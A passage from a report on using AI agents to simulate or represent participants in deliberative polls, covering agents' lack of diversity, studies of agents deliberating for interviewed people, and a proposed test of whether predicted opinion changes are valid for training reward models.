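The lack of diversity among the agents would distort training data even if the predicted averages were correct. Jang and colleagues report that two South Koreans of the same sex, education, age group and region gave identical first and second choices on national survey questions 4 to 8 percent of the time, while two matching GPT-6-sol agents did so 46 to 47 percent of the time. A soft label that should be 60 percent could easily come out as 95 percent, and the reward model would then score answers as if a divided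 public were nearly unanimous.

Jang and colleagues see more promise in using simulated discussions to find arguments. During a discussion, their agents roughly doubled the number of distinct reasons they gave. Organizers could use these reasons to look for gaps in a forum's briefing material, although nobody has yet tested whether they cover what real participants would raise.

### Agents that deliberate for a person

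An agent could also interview a real person and then argue for that person's views. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) tested this with 746 Americans in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*. Each participant helped divide a budget among four AI safety priorities in three ways: by joining a discussion with four AI agents, by sending an agent to that discussion, and by giving an interview to a single AI system that then wrote the budget.

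Participants rated their satisfaction at 7.6 out of 10 for joining in person, 6.9 for sending an agent and 6.1 for the single system. Agents closed 68 percent of the gap between the single system and joining in person on a longer satisfaction questionnaire, but only 58 percent on the direct comparison of the three methods. They closed 82 percent of the gap in perceived fairness, and the remaining difference was not significant.

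People can be satisfied with an agent that represents their present opinion well but cannot predict how that opinion would change. The agents relied on an interview held before the discussion, so they expressed first-wave opinions in it. Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that the absent person cannot reconsider. Participants' own budgets did change, by 15.4 percentage points after they took part in person and 13.9 after they sent an agent. But nobody filled in the budget twice without doing either, so it is unclear how much of each change was chance.

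The group's decision also depended on how people instructed their agents. In 5,947 discussions between agents representing invented people, an agent moved the final budget closer to its person's wishes if it wrote longer messages, cooperated less, asked for specific numbers or spoke later. The underlying model also affected the result. An assertive instruction changed the result directly, whereas a deliberative poll restrains assertive speakers through time limits and private final ratings.

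An interview on the topic seems to help an agent express a particular person's view. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public platform where agents deliberate for their users. Opinions on the same topic had an average similarity of 0.745 (1 means identical) when agents wrote them from general memories of their users, and 0.649 when agents wrote them after an interview on the topic, though only 33 opinions came from such interviews. Longer memories did not make the opinions more distinctive.

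The platform also lets users edit or withdraw what an agent wrote for them, and it emails them weekly to request a review of one of the agent's recent actions. If users first read the strongest arguments from the discussion, their corrections would provide a modest second wave of data from real people. Provided enough users responded, this would give a developer better evidence than a prediction.

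### What a valid prediction would have to match

To test a prediction method, a developer could give it every participant's first-wave answers and hide the second-wave answers on some proposals. Its predicted changes should be closer to the actual changes than a prediction of no change. The method should also predict the control group's answers, because a model that predicts the same change with and without deliberation captures only the change that occurs when people answer twice.

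Predictions used as training data should reproduce not only the average but also the shares in favor, opposed and undecided, the differences between groups, and the number of people who switch sides. They should also depend on the content of the event. If the predicted change stays the same without the briefing and the discussion, the method is not predicting the effect of deliberation. The predicted change stayed nearly the same when the Shin-Kori agents could not see one another's contributions. The test also needs polls whose results were not in the model's training data.

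The existing AI polls are too small for a precise version of this test. The American poll had 393 participants and 244 controls, so most of the variation in its adjusted changes is probably due to chance. Halving the standard error would take four times as many people in each group, or about 1,600 participants and 1,000 controls. Combining several forums would help if they asked the same questions.

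Passing this test would show only that a method can predict ratings of general proposals. Training a reward model requires judgments of particular responses, and the published forum results contain none. Organizers could collect some by asking each participant to compare ten pairs of chatbot responses at the end of the second survey. A forum the size of the American one in 2023 would produce 3,930 judgments, enough for about ten on each of nearly 400 pairs. A developer could use half the pairs to adjust a prediction method and the other half to test it. If the control group judged the same pairs, comparing the two groups would show whether deliberation changes which responses people prefer.
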